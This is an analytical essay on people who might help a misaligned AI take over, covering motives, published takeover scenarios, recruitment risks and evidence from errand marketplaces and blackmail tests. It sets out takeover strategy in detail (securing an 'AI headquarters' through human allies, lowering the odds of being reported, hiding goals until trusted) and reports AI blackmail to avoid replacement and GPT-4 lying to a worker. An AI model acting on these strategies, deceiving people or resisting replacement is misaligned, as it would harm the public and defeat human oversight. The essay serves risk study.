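# Humans who might side with AI in an AI takeover

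## What does it mean for a person to side with an AI?

In an AI takeover, AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against the will of most humans. The possibility is a central worry of AI safety research, which studies how advanced AI could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Some people might help an AI take over, as people have often helped outsiders rule their neighbours for pay, for office, out of fear or out of conviction, though discussions of takeover usually treat humanity as a single side. It isn't obvious what counts as siding with an AI, because a person can help one without knowing it, under threat, or while believing that it works for them.

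### The picture of AIs against humanity

The AI in these stories is usually misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers and users did not intend and would reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how this could happen without anyone wanting it. Developers train AI systems partly by rewarding them, but the reward only approximates what the developers want, so a capable system may find unintended ways to collect it. Training also shapes what a system does while leaving its reasons obscure. Many different goals would produce the same good behaviour in training, and the differences may appear only later, in circumstances that the training never covered. A misaligned system need not be malicious. Rendall and colleagues quote Stephen Hawking's remark that someone in charge of a hydroelectric project will flood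 an anthill without hating ants. The system need not be conscious either, since it can plan and compete whether or not it feels anything.

Researchers use "misaligned" in several ways. One definition in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) is more closely tied to takeover. It calls a system misaligned if it "optimizes for undesirable effects in the real world", but it doesn't specify who must find the effects undesirable. An AI that faithfully carries out the orders of the dictator who built it has dreadful effects. But if misalignment is a gap between an AI's goals and its makers' intentions, this AI is not misaligned, and the problem is the dictator.

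To take over, an AI would need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in power large enough to dominate everyone else. The term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) quotes his 2014 definition, which refers to advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The paper treats gaining the advantage and using it to cause a catastrophe as separate steps, and does not assume that gaining it is itself a catastrophe. The EA Forum entry *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the advantage is relative to what others can do. A technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may be harder to achieve than destruction, since the winner must also be safe from attack afterwards.

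In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales (2025) describes three ways an AI takeover could disempower people. They could suffer domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over them, or incapacitation, where they lose the power to get food and shelter, form friendships and build a good life. Humanity could also suffer disenfranchisement, where AI systems rather than humans decide how civilisation develops. Losing control over humanity's future is closest to disenfranchisement. An AI could pay its helpers well and let them keep their homes, but they would still have no more say over the future than the people they helped it defeat.

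The phrase "against the will of most humans" distinguishes a takeover from a handover, in which humans survive and deliberately entrust the direction of their future to an AI they judge benevolent. The distinction is not sharp, because an AI might change what people want until they ask for what suits it. Bales does not count this as disenfranchisement but thinks it raises similar issues.

In the common picture of an AI takeover, AI systems come to outthink people, their goals conflict with human interests, they hide the conflict until nobody can stop them, and then they disempower everybody. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) sketch roughly this sequence in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and add that by the time anyone uncovers the scheming, the AI may have copied itself many times and compromised the systems designed to shut it down. Holden Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us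 Combined*, on Cold Takes, most plainly describes the conflict as AIs against humans. If AIs share goals that differ from ours and coordinate, he writes, what matters is "the total number and resources of AIs vs. humans". But not every human is on the human side in his scenario, since the AIs recruit human allies to rent property and servers for them.

### Knowledge, freedom and motive

We can sort most of the ways a person could help an AI take over by whether she knows what she is helping and whether she is free to refuse.

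Three invented people side with an AI for different reasons. The paid collaborator, Marta, manages a data centre and rents unregistered machines to an AI that has escaped from its developer, because it pays four times the market rate. The status-seeker is a provincial politician whose party has passed him over twice. He lets the same AI run his campaign and agrees to govern the region on its behalf once it controls the country. The believer is a researcher who copies the AI's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, to a server abroad because she thinks a greater mind has the better claim to the future. She is also a successionist, a person who thinks that AI should, or may rightly, replace humanity as the holder of the future. All three know what the AI is and what it is after, and all three could refuse to help it.

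Suppose an engineer at a power company hands over his passwords after the AI sends him photographs of his daughter's walk to school. He knows as much as Marta does, but we would not ordinarily call him free. A machinist might act freely without knowing that he is helping an AI. He makes parts for what he believes is a warehouse robotics start-up, and he has only heard its founder on the phone. Karnofsky imagines such help on a large scale, with humans, some of them unwitting, manufacturing robots that contain back doors for the AIs. A person can also lack both knowledge and freedom, like a clerk who gives in to blackmail and assumes the blackmailer is a criminal gang.

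A collaborator is a person who knowingly helps an AI gain power over other humans, whatever the motive. An unwitting helper is a person who helps such an AI without knowing what the help is for. By these definitions the engineer is a collaborator, though his lack of freedom matters a great deal in deciding how much to blame him. Distinguishing these cases also helps with prevention. Protecting his family might have kept the engineer loyal but would have made no difference to Marta, and a single honest letter might have stopped the machinist.

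Neither question has a simple yes-or-no answer. A person may know that she is dealing with an AI but not that it is misaligned, or know that it is misaligned but not see that it is gathering power. A misaligned AI would have reason to keep her from finding out, since *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* argues that such an AI has an incentive to hide its true objective until humans can no longer interfere. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) raises the possibility that AI systems could win public support by taking on human traits and cultivating emotional attachment, or persuade their developers to grant them more autonomy and resources. A developer who agrees for these reasons knows that he is helping an AI but is mistaken about what the help is for, which makes him an unwitting helper. A person can also help by doing nothing. Rendall and colleagues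 suggest that a superintelligent AI might persuade people to leave it plugged in.

How freely someone acts is also a matter of degree. Some people fall between the cases of the engineer's photographs and Marta's fee, such as those who would lose a job by refusing, or who think the AI will win anyway and fear being on the wrong side when it does.

Taking an AI's money is not by itself collaboration. Bales observes that if AI systems grow rich and hire people, the work need not reduce those people's power to live well and could even increase it. A cook in the canteen of an AI-run company hardly helps the AI gain power over others, just as a baker who sells bread to ministers hardly props up the government. Marta's case is different because she is selling the AI a place to run out of reach of the people who would switch it off. Many cases will fall in between, such as that of an accountant who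 only suspects that something is wrong.

Some people might side with an AI out of hostility to another human group, a motive missing from lists that stop at money, status, fear and belief. A colonel losing a civil war, for example, might accept an AI's offer to run his drones and break his enemy's codes, though he understands that the AI will end the war in control of both armies. He does not want AI to rule, has no interest in being rich, and has not been threatened, but he would rather lose his country to a machine than to the people who shelled his home town. Whole states could act from the same motive. Rendall and colleagues quote Lukas Gloor, who imagined an AI sending copies of its source code, with engineering instructions, to foreign governments with "little to lose and a lot to gain" and promising to help them attain world domination. Such a government might see itself as using the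 AI against its rivals, and it need not dislike humanity or have any opinion about the rights of machines.

Hostility between human groups belongs among these motives because it does not depend on any feeling about AI. Someone who sides with an AI out of belief must first adopt an unusual belief, but hostility between groups is already common, and an AI would only have to find it.

### Takeovers, coups and sympathy for machines

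A person who uses an obedient AI to seize power is not siding with it, because the AI is carrying out that person's wishes and a human rules at the end. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar analyse this danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. AI could remove that check by supplying a workforce loyal to one person. The loyalty might be open, as when a head of state insists that military robots obey him before anyone else, or secret, built in by someone at the company that made the systems. Alternatively, a few people might keep the most powerful AI for themselves and use it to plan, hack or build weapons.

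So the test is who could overrule whom once the contest is over. It does not settle which outcome is worse. In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) argues that a human takeover would plausibly be worse, partly because he expects future AI systems to live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. He calls this a rough research note and has limited confidence in it. If he is right, someone could conceivably help an AI in order to stop a particular human from taking power.

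The two kinds of event can be hard to separate, as in one of the stories in *AI-Enabled Coups*. In 2030 the American government puts all its advanced AI work into a single project led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the human researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He fears that Pentagon officials will turn his technology into a weapon, so he consults an AI adviser that nobody else can use, and it proposes making all future systems secretly loyal to him. He orders his AI workforce to do this, each generation passes the loyalty on to the next, and outside testers don't find it. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state.

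As written, this is a human coup. Suppose instead that the adviser is misaligned and skilled at hiding it. It gives the same advice, Reeves sends away the same researchers, who were the people most likely to have noticed something wrong, and the same robots surround the same building. But the loyalty that the systems have been passing down is to the AI's goals. Reeves appears to govern for a day, or for some years, until he gives an order that doesn't suit the AI and finds out that he was an unwitting helper all along. Forethought describes this possibility in general terms, saying that a coup that relies on deceptively misaligned AI might well succeed for a time, until the AI systems seize power themselves. It also notes that people are less likely to attempt a coup with obviously misaligned systems. A coup therefore becomes a takeover when the AI deceives the plotter, or when the plotter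 has suspicions and goes ahead anyway, in which case he has moved some way toward being a collaborator.

Caring about the welfare of AI systems is different from siding with an AI in a takeover. Some people think that AI systems might have experiences that matter morally, now or in the future, and that if so, we should treat them decently. That view doesn't settle who should govern, just as a person can oppose battery cages without wanting animals to have political power. An AI could also take over the world without feeling anything, or suffer without having any ambitions. Karnofsky makes a similar distinction in reply to readers who say that AIs have rights too. He grants that perhaps they should have rights, and that in that case a compromise that let both sides coexist would be welcome. But he expects AIs able to defeat humanity outright to run the world according to whatever goals they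 happen to have.

Groups attached to AI systems or to their rights are better described as AI-sympathetic factions, since they may or may not favour AI rule. A campaigner against deleting possibly conscious systems might also want AI companies to slow down, believing that nobody should mass-produce minds they do not understand. An AI seeking power might find it easier to gain a hearing in such a faction than elsewhere, so members have reason to be careful. But treating them as collaborators in advance would be a mistake and would give them a grievance.

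### What defection does to the balance

These distinctions matter because human helpers affect how strong an AI is relative to its opponents. AI takeover is commonly pictured as an AI gaining a decisive strategic advantage, which is a lead over others. A person who defects to the AI both weakens its opponents and strengthens the AI.

Suppose, purely for illustration, that we could score each side's power, and that humanity had 100 points and the AIs had 70. If people who control 15 of humanity's points sided with the AIs, the score would be 85 to 85. A 15-point transfer closes a 30-point gap because it lowers humanity's total and raises the AIs' total by the same amount. An unwitting helper's contribution has the same effect while it lasts, but it is harder to account for because nobody, including the helper, has subtracted it from humanity's total. Coerced help may count for less, since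 an engineer who gave up his passwords because his daughter was threatened will presumably change them once she is safe.

Power is not a simple sum, and the number of people on each side is a poor measure of it. A million admirers who can offer an AI only their approval would change the balance of power less than one official with authority over a large data centre. Some helpers might also give an AI something it lacks and cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a legal identity or the ability to act physically inside a particular building. They would then be worth more to the AI than they had been to the human side.

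AI systems could also side with humans. Bales suggests that if several AI systems compete and none holds a decisive strategic advantage, humans might form alliances with some systems against others. Each side could then include both humans and AIs.

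## Why would an AI trying to take over need human helpers?

An AI runs on machines that other people own and can shut off. It has no hands, and legal systems do not treat it as a person who can sign a lease or hold land. In an appendix to his 2022 Cold Takes post, Holden Karnofsky describes how human helpers could make up for these weaknesses, and how a little early help could lead to a lot of power later.

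### From a few helpers to a protected base

Karnofsky asks what would happen if AI systems around the world coordinated to overthrow humanity, a premise he does not defend in the post. He assumes these AIs can do roughly what a capable person can do working remotely from a computer. They need not be far smarter than people, because their strength comes from their numbers.

Training an AI takes far more computing than running it. Karnofsky adapts his figures from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates how much computing a human-level AI would need. He supposes that training takes 10^30 operations and that running one copy takes 10^14 operations per second. The computing used for training could then run one copy for 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. So a company that had just trained such a system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million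 copies for a year each. That is more than a hundred times the number of people in the American armed forces, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more machines and run more copies.

But if everybody realised what the AIs were doing, people could shut down or attack the relatively few places where most of the servers are. The AIs therefore need what Karnofsky calls an "AI headquarters", property under their control where they can safely run servers, do research and build equipment. To get one, the AIs could give human allies valuable inventions and ways of making money, and the allies would rent servers and buy property in their own names. Since the headquarters would officially belong to a human, the authorities might find it very hard to notice the danger or respond to it.

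Once the base exists, the AIs there make money and use it to buy more property and computing power, build factories and recruit more allies. Eventually they have enough weapons and allies that governments hesitate to attack the base, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today. By then, outsiders might see that the AIs want autonomy and are behaving badly, but still not know how large the threat is. When the AIs at the base are strong enough to attack, AIs elsewhere join in, including those that people were relying on for their defence.

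Karnofsky also considers a more cautious world, in which people let human-level AI use only a tiny share of the available computing power. Human allies matter more there because the AI starts almost alone. A single escaped system makes a few copies of itself and recruits a few people, who rent more and more machines for it as the money comes in. To an outsider, they might look like any group renting servers to trade on the financial markets. Karnofsky uses the researcher Carl Shulman's phrase "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks" to describe a world with so much computing power for hire.

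An AI might not need human allies. Karnofsky lists other ways to get a headquarters, such as exploiting security flaws in a company's servers and using them while appearing to work for the company. He also notes that nobody has to turn up in person to rent server time, so an AI might pose as a customer. But an AI would struggle to hold on to property for years without people to deal with inspections, tax returns and lawsuits.

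### What people can do that software cannot

Human helpers could offer an AI at least five kinds of help: legal ownership, physical work, access, political cover and armed force.

An AI would need a person to own property on its behalf, because a legal owner must be able to sign documents, appear in court and answer for debts. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel raised this difficulty with Shulman, pointing out that banks want a physical person to open an account and that regulations slow everything down. Shulman agreed that an AI would not build "a nation-scale military" out of stolen money, but he thought the money would matter because the AI could use it to hire people to do things in the physical world.

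An AI trying to take over would need people for physical work such as laying foundations, connecting cables and replacing failed parts. It might design a better cooling system for a data centre in minutes, but somebody would have to carry in the pipes. Robots could do some of this work, but people would first have to build them and deliver them to the site.

Human helpers can give an AI access, getting it past barriers that depend on who a person is or where they are. An AI can attack a computer system, but it cannot be a guard whom everyone at the site has known for ten years or a chief executive whose approval a decision requires. Karnofsky suggests that an AI might use threats to get cooperation from political leaders or the heads of companies that run many AIs, and that this would open up further strategies. An employee can also provide access by seeing an odd log entry and not reporting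 it.

An AI cannot vote, so it would need political cover from people whose opinions count when others decide whether to switch it off. In an interview for 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky, who had by then joined the AI company Anthropic, imagined an AI that befriends a great many people and tells them that it has no privacy or property and that its makers treat it unfairly. When it later does something alarming, it can present this as a protest, and anyone who moves against it will anger its friends. Most of these friends would belong to an AI-sympathetic faction rather than be collaborators, because they would know about the AI's grievance but not its aims. Karnofsky's remedy is to watch how relationships between people and AIs develop, and to treat AI systems well so that they have less to complain about.

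As long as people hold the weapons, an AI would find it hard to use armed force on its own. It might already be operating some drones, but to defend territory against a state it would probably need soldiers to fight for it or a government to protect it.

A government could provide all five kinds of help at once. It can grant land, assign workers, give access to restricted sites, represent the AI abroad and defend it against foreign attack. An AI that won over one government might not need to recruit anyone else in secret.

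### Helpers in the published scenarios

Governments are central to the scenario Shulman described to Patel. Like the AI Lukas Gloor imagined, an AI that had taken control of its own servers could copy itself abroad and offer its services to countries that are behind in AI. Shulman named North Korea, Russia and China as possibilities. The country would provide workers and infrastructure for robots and server farms under the AI's control, in return for technology that let it catch up. Trust would be a problem, but the AI could provide some benefits that the government could check immediately. It could also point out that if this government refused, another might accept.

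Patel wondered what government would be stupid enough to help an AI build a robot army. Shulman hoped none would, but he thought an AI might argue that it had never elected the officials who claimed authority over it, that it had no particular wish to harm humanity, and that treating its helpers well would take few of its resources. It could also threaten a whole population, or individual leaders whose movements it knew. Shulman did not think persuasion would always work, since people resist it, and he treated it as one tool among several.

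In AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, people help an AI take over without making a bargain with it. OpenBrain, an invented American company, comes to depend on an AI called Agent-4, whose goals secretly differ from the company's. Researchers find worrying signs but no proof. A committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 because they fear that a Chinese rival will overtake them. Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4. Members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders consult Agent-5 for hours a day and usually take its advice. It persuades the armed forces to give it a large role by warning them about Chinese weapons, while the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

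In a scenario by Kokotajlo and colleagues, Wall Street puts trillions of dollars into special economic zones, where people who lost their jobs to AI earn very high salaries building factories. An AI called Agent-5 directs them through their phones and augmented-reality glasses. Investors provide property, workers provide labour, officials provide access and political cover, and generals provide weapons. Hardly any of them are collaborators. Agent-5 might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it is sure nobody will find out. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that the story would make sense even if Agent-5 were no better at politics than a typical corporate lobbyist.

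The two scenarios differ in what people know when the AI needs their help. Agent-5 has everyone's trust, so people help it by doing their jobs. In Shulman's account, the AI that approaches a foreign government has already broken away from its makers, and the people it deals with know that. An AI that can keep people's trust therefore has little reason to look for collaborators. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that in many ways the best strategy for an AI planning a takeover would be to do nothing at all. It would be helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more, until it was too late for them to change their minds.

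The AI may not be able to wait that long. Rob Wiblin, interviewing Karnofsky, pointed out that a newer model might replace the AI first, and that the AI could not know whether the newer model would share its goals. Karnofsky agreed that this might create a deadline. Shulman also expected some AIs to act early, either because later generations would replace them or because somebody might uncover them first. Collaborators would be most useful to an AI in this position, because it needs a safe place before people trust it enough to give it one.

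These scenarios can show that a sequence of events is coherent, but they are not evidence that people would in fact help, and other evidence is needed to judge how readily real people accept such offers. Kokotajlo and colleagues compare predicting the strategy of such a capable AI to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also tell a story of disaster in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but present it only as an example, according to the review on Astral Codex Ten. According to a review in Lawfare, the questions the book leaves open include whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity. The scenarios are also not independent of one another, as Karnofsky thanks Shulman for discussing his post.

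### How long the need lasts

An AI that destroyed humanity today would soon stop running, because its power stations would fail and nobody would replace its broken chips. No existing network of factories can reproduce itself without people. In 2026 robots weld car bodies, place components on circuit boards and carry shelves around warehouses, and some factories run for long periods with few people on the floor. But people install and repair the machines, do the work the machines can't, and mine and transport much of what the factories use. Making advanced chips without people would be harder still, because it depends on specialised suppliers in many countries.

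Shulman told Patel that this dependence restrains an AI, since a war that wrecked human industry would also wreck the AI's means of survival. The restraint would disappear if the AI acquired what he called a seed, a compact set of equipment that can make more than it loses to decay and gradually rebuild an industrial economy. With today's technology a seed would have to be enormous, so an AI would first have to develop better technology. An AI might also accept losing many of its copies as long as some survived with the seed. He argued that little would then stop it from using weapons of mass destruction against everyone else.

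In the AI 2027 scenario, people lose their importance within about two years. By the end of 2028 the special economic zones produce a million robots a month. The robot economy could double in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it grow faster, so people are still useful to it but no longer necessary. By late 2029 they realise they are obsolete, though many still go through the motions of their old jobs, and in mid-2030 the AI kills nearly all of them.

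Kokotajlo and colleagues defend this speed by comparing it with car production. The world economy now doubles about every twenty years, but a modern car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. Car factories do not make more car factories, or the mines and power stations that supply them, so the comparison shows only that fast growth is physically plausible. The forecast assumes that superintelligent systems will design the robots and direct the construction, and nothing that robots can do in 2026 tests that assumption.

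Helpers lose bargaining power as machines become able to replace them. Marta can charge the escaped AI a high price for her machines only while it has few other places to run. Suppose a site earns an AI £10,000 a day and stops working without its one specialist technician. If nobody else can do her job, she can ask for almost £10,000 a day. Once a robot can do the same work for £300 a day, she can ask for at most £300. When the robot's cost falls to £5 a day, the AI will not pay her enough to live on. She is as good at her job as before, but the AI loses almost nothing if she leaves.

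Human allies can become less important even before robots replace them. Shulman observed that an AI needs fewer allies if it makes each one stronger. He recalled that American forces, with weapons that could find and hit their targets, inflicted casualties at a ratio of something like 100 to 1 in the initial fighting of the Iraq wars. An AI that could improve one small country's weapons that much would not need ten of them. The countries it approached later would have less to offer and would get worse terms.

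An AI would stop needing some kinds of human help sooner than others. Better robots would replace physical workers first, and an automated army would replace soldiers. But robots can't own land, so legal owners might remain useful for longer than electricians, as long as courts and police could still enforce the law against the AI. Legislators could also end the need for human owners by allowing AI systems to hold property. Political allies would remain useful until nobody could switch the AI off.

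Any threat by helpers to stop cooperating if the AI mistreats them also weakens. Shulman thought that an AI in control of a territory could watch everyone there through the cameras and microphones in billions of smartphones, making rebellion hopeless. If he is right, helpers would have to use their bargaining power early, while the AI still needed them, which is also when they would know least about what it intended.

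### The risk that a recruit informs

The main objection to the idea that an AI would build a secret network of human allies is that anyone it tries to recruit may report it. One report might expose the other allies, since an investigator who finds an unexplained server can ask who paid for it.

If each person an AI approaches for help has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others, the chance that 50 people all stay quiet is 0.95^50, or about 8%. That leaves a 92% chance of at least one report. If each person's chance of reporting is only 1%, the chance of at least one report among 50 is 39%. At least one report becomes more likely than not after 14 approaches at 5%, and after 69 at 1%.

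An AI will usually have to approach more people than it recruits. If one person in five says yes, it has to approach 50 people to get ten collaborators. Those ten can also change their minds later, out of remorse or fear or for a reward. If each has a 1% chance of informing on the AI in any month, the chance that at least one does so within two years is about 91%. These percentages are only illustrative, but even a fairly loyal network becomes riskier as it grows and as time passes.

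An AI's attempts to recruit people would probably tend to succeed or fail together, because it would use similar methods on everyone. This makes it less likely that anyone reports it. Suppose it approaches 50 people, and there is a one-in-five chance that its approach contains a flaw that people recognise. If the flaw is there, each person has a 25% chance of reporting it, and if not, nobody reports anything. Each person's overall chance of reporting is 5%, but the chance of at least one report is about 20%, compared with 92% if the approaches were independent. The drawback for the AI is that if the flaw is there, around a dozen people will report similar stories, which are harder to dismiss than a single report.

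The AI could also choose its recruits carefully. Shulman expected it to know far more about the people it dealt with than a human negotiator would, which would make each person it approached less likely to report it. But Karnofsky warned that many AIs will not always be rational, and some may cause trouble when doing so is foolish. A clumsy attempt by one system could alert people to the more careful ones.

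Even when someone does report, the warning may have little effect. In AI 2027, an insider leaks the researchers' memo to the *New York Times*. The public is furious, Congress issues subpoenas, and the government sets up a committee, which still votes to keep using Agent-4. According to the summary of AI 2027, the people who go on working against the AI afterwards "are discredited". But Kokotajlo and colleagues also wrote another ending that starts from the same vote, in which the United States brings in outside oversight and humans remain in control. In both versions, the leak at least creates an opportunity to stop, because it leads to the committee's vote.

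Informers also have to be believed, which is harder without evidence. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that many customers use AI models under agreements that require all records of the conversation to be deleted. After a serious incident, investigators might be unable to tell whether the AI or the person using it was responsible. An informer whose messages had been deleted would likewise have nothing to support a strange story. Karnofsky suggests keeping records securely for a limited period, which would make informers more credible.

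Unwitting helpers cannot inform on an AI they don't know about, so an AI could employ fifty people like the machinist without increasing the kind of risk calculated above. But it would have to limit itself to requests that would not make a sensible person ask questions. Some of the helpers might also work out the truth, and they would have less reason to stay quiet than a collaborator, who has done something to be ashamed of.

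The objection applies only to an AI that still has something to hide. In Shulman's scenario, the AI's makers may already know it has escaped when it makes its offer to a foreign government, so a government that reported the offer would tell them little new. For an AI that recruits openly, the harder problem is getting anyone to believe its promises.

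## Would people help an AI for money, under threat or by mistake?

People already run errands for AI systems, and researchers have measured how readily AI models resort to blackmail and how well they persuade strangers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody has reported a misaligned AI recruiting people for a takeover, but some of it is much more relevant than the rest.

### Errands for AI agents

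An AI agent is a system that uses software tools to pursue a task, often with little supervision. In February 2026 the software engineer Alexander Liteplo and his co-founder Patricia Tani launched RentAHuman, a website where agents can hire people for physical jobs. According to heise online's *Rent a human*, an agent can search profiles by skill or place and message someone directly, or post a task with a budget and wait for applications. The site holds the money until the requester approves proof of the work. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* lists some early offers. One agent offered $100 to anyone who stood in a crowded spot with a sign saying an AI had paid them to hold it. Another offered $5 each for photographs of things an AI might find confusing, and a third posted a job fetching a registered package from a post office.

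Soon after the launch, Financial Express' *Beyond the bot* cited the site's own figures of more than 160,000 people offering their services and 81 agents posting jobs, or about two thousand people for each agent. The company now advertises more than 787,000 profiles. But creating a profile commits nobody to anything, and many people probably signed up out of curiosity.

Finished jobs are much harder to find. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings that the site showed publicly on 20 February 2026, with a median price of $25 per worker. Only 37 were marked "completed", and the site recorded no filled places for 35 of these, apparently because a requester can close a listing without hiring anyone. Another 39 were marked "assigned", so requesters had at least picked some workers. As a test, one of the two researchers applied for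 a job that required following an Instagram page, did the task and sent in a screenshot, but the requester never accepted the application or paid. The reporter who wrote Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) earned nothing either.

By the end of May the site had more listings, though it is unclear how many came from AIs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 981 listings, all but one from this site, and found that requesters had already cancelled 531. Excluding advertisements and posts that asked for no work left 779 of the 981. Of these, 72 came from accounts labelled as agents or bots, which used only 20 display names. Two rival sites were almost empty.

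The site's labels are a poor guide to whether a human or an AI is hiring. In the February sample, the site labelled 300 of 303 requesters as human, though 99 of the 303 listings came through channels meant for software. A person can use a software channel, and a program can operate an ordinary web browser, so neither figure shows how many AIs were acting on their own. YeckehZaare studied what requesters asked for and had no data on work done or money paid.

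Still, the listings give some idea of what people will consider doing for small sums. Mehta and Deshkumar found eight that asked workers to create accounts in bulk, a common preparation for fraud. One paid $12 to $15 for each new Gmail and Google Voice account and drew 87 applications. A request for help with one-time passcodes, which protect accounts against intruders, drew 79. Some applicants may not have understood what they were applying for, and applying is easier than doing the work. But an AI that wanted many accounts in other people's names would apparently not have to offer much money.

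Neither study shows anyone selling an AI something whose betrayal would have serious consequences. Just under half of the 779 listings from May required physical-world action, and more than 90% of the February jobs allowed remote work. An AI trying to build a protected base would need a site, someone to sign the lease, and electricians for months.

### People who sell access

Marta, the data-centre manager who rents machines to an escaped AI, would risk her career and perhaps prison. That makes her more comparable to people who have sold secrets or access to human buyers than to protesters.

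American intelligence officers have long summed up the motives of people who spy against their own country as MICE, which stands for money, ideology, compromise (usually blackmail) and ego. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer in debt, began selling the names of the agency's Soviet sources to Moscow in 1985 and continued until the FBI arrested him in 1994. Moscow paid him around two million dollars and executed several of the people he named. Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, spied for Cuba until 2001 because she objected to American policy in Latin America, and she took almost no money.

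Ames is the more troubling precedent. He knew who was buying and could guess what would happen to the people he named, but he still did it for money. If some people will do that for a hostile government, some would probably do it for a hostile AI.

Famous cases can't show how many people would help, because the public hears about the spies who were caught and seldom about the employees who turned an offer down. One refusal that did become public came in 2020, when a Russian named Egor Kriuchkov offered a Tesla employee a million dollars to plant malicious software in the company's network. The employee told Tesla, Tesla told the FBI, and agents arrested Kriuchkov. An AI that tried to recruit people would also risk being reported, and in this case a very large bribe did not remove that risk.

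The size of the bribe does matter. Suppose a manager expects to earn another £1.5 million before she retires, and thinks that selling access carries a 10% chance of losing all of it. Even if she cared only about money, she would want more than £150,000. Fear of prison, loyalty to her colleagues or dislike of the buyer's plans would raise her price. An AI with enough stolen or earned money could pay that much. But the fact that thousands of people will consider a $25 errand is almost no evidence of how many managers would take £150,000, or how many would call the police.

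An AI might also be a less reliable customer than a government. Ames could expect Moscow to go on paying him, and to take him in if he had to flee. An AI that has escaped from its makers can't promise either with much confidence, although it could pay in advance.

### Helping without knowing

Someone who would refuse a bribe may still help an AI by mistake. In 2023, when researchers were testing OpenAI's GPT-4 before its release, the model asked a worker on the errands site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out. The worker asked whether it was a robot. GPT-4 replied that it had a visual impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers gave the model a good deal of help, so the case is weak evidence of what GPT-4 could have done alone. It does show that a person can suspect they are dealing with a program and still be persuaded to help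 it.

On the newer marketplace, a worker would often have no reason to ask whether a requester was a person or a program. Mehta and Deshkumar point out that workers had no reliable way to tell, since the site labeled nearly everyone human. YeckehZaare found that 31% of the listings he examined asked workers to prove who they were, while nobody had verified the requesters' labels.

Some of the February listings also seem to involve no human on the hiring side. One automated system posted seven jobs asking workers to phone a particular organisation and send what they learned to a web address, where software would collect it. An agent calling itself Clawdia asked for someone to deliver a particular item to a particular person in Barcelona at an exact time. Another account offered $90 for the design of a robot shell, wrote "I need a body" and received 31 applications. Mehta and Deshkumar cannot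 rule out that people were behind such accounts, and the last one could easily be a joke.

They also describe how someone might combine such jobs. One worker opens verified accounts, a second uses them to pose as a professional in interviews and meetings, and neither needs to know that the other exists. Each sees only a slightly odd freelance job. The machinist who makes parts for a robotics start-up he has only spoken to on the phone also doesn't know what he is contributing to, and his job looks normal.

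Present-day evidence applies best to unwitting help. A courier could not tell a delivery for a misaligned AI from a delivery for a florist, so the fact that couriers work for strangers today is good evidence that they would unknowingly work for an AI. Larger projects would be harder for the AI to disguise. Forging an identity can be split into harmless-looking tasks for two or three workers, but building a server farm would take hundreds, some of whom would have to deal with planning officers, insurers and the electricity company, and at least a few of those people have jobs that involve asking questions.

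### What the blackmail tests measured

Anthropic's *Agentic misalignment*, published in June 2025, is the most widely reported evidence on threats by AI. Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, each playing Alex, an agent that handles email for a fictional company. Alex can read everyone's messages and send its own without approval. In the main version, Alex is instructed to serve American interests. It then learns from the emails that the company is moving away from that goal and that a new system with different aims will replace it later that day. It also learns that Kyle Johnson, the executive behind the change, is having an affair.

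The researchers ran each model 100 times and counted how often it used the affair as a threat. They also tried a version in which Alex had no special goal and the replacement would have the same aims, so that the only pressure was the replacement itself. Some of the rates were:

| Model | Replacement and conflicting goals | Replacement only |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% |
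| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | 0% |

When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, no model blackmailed anyone. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage cut its blackmail rate from 96% to 37%. In a separate run, the researchers asked the same model to consider whether it was in a test. It blackmailed 55% of the time when it stated that the situation was real and 6.5% of the time when it stated that it was in a test.

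These rates come from a scenario that the researchers designed to leave the models few options. They repeatedly rewrote the prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and the emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Johnson's mind and that the rest of the board could not be reached. Anthropic said at the time that it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

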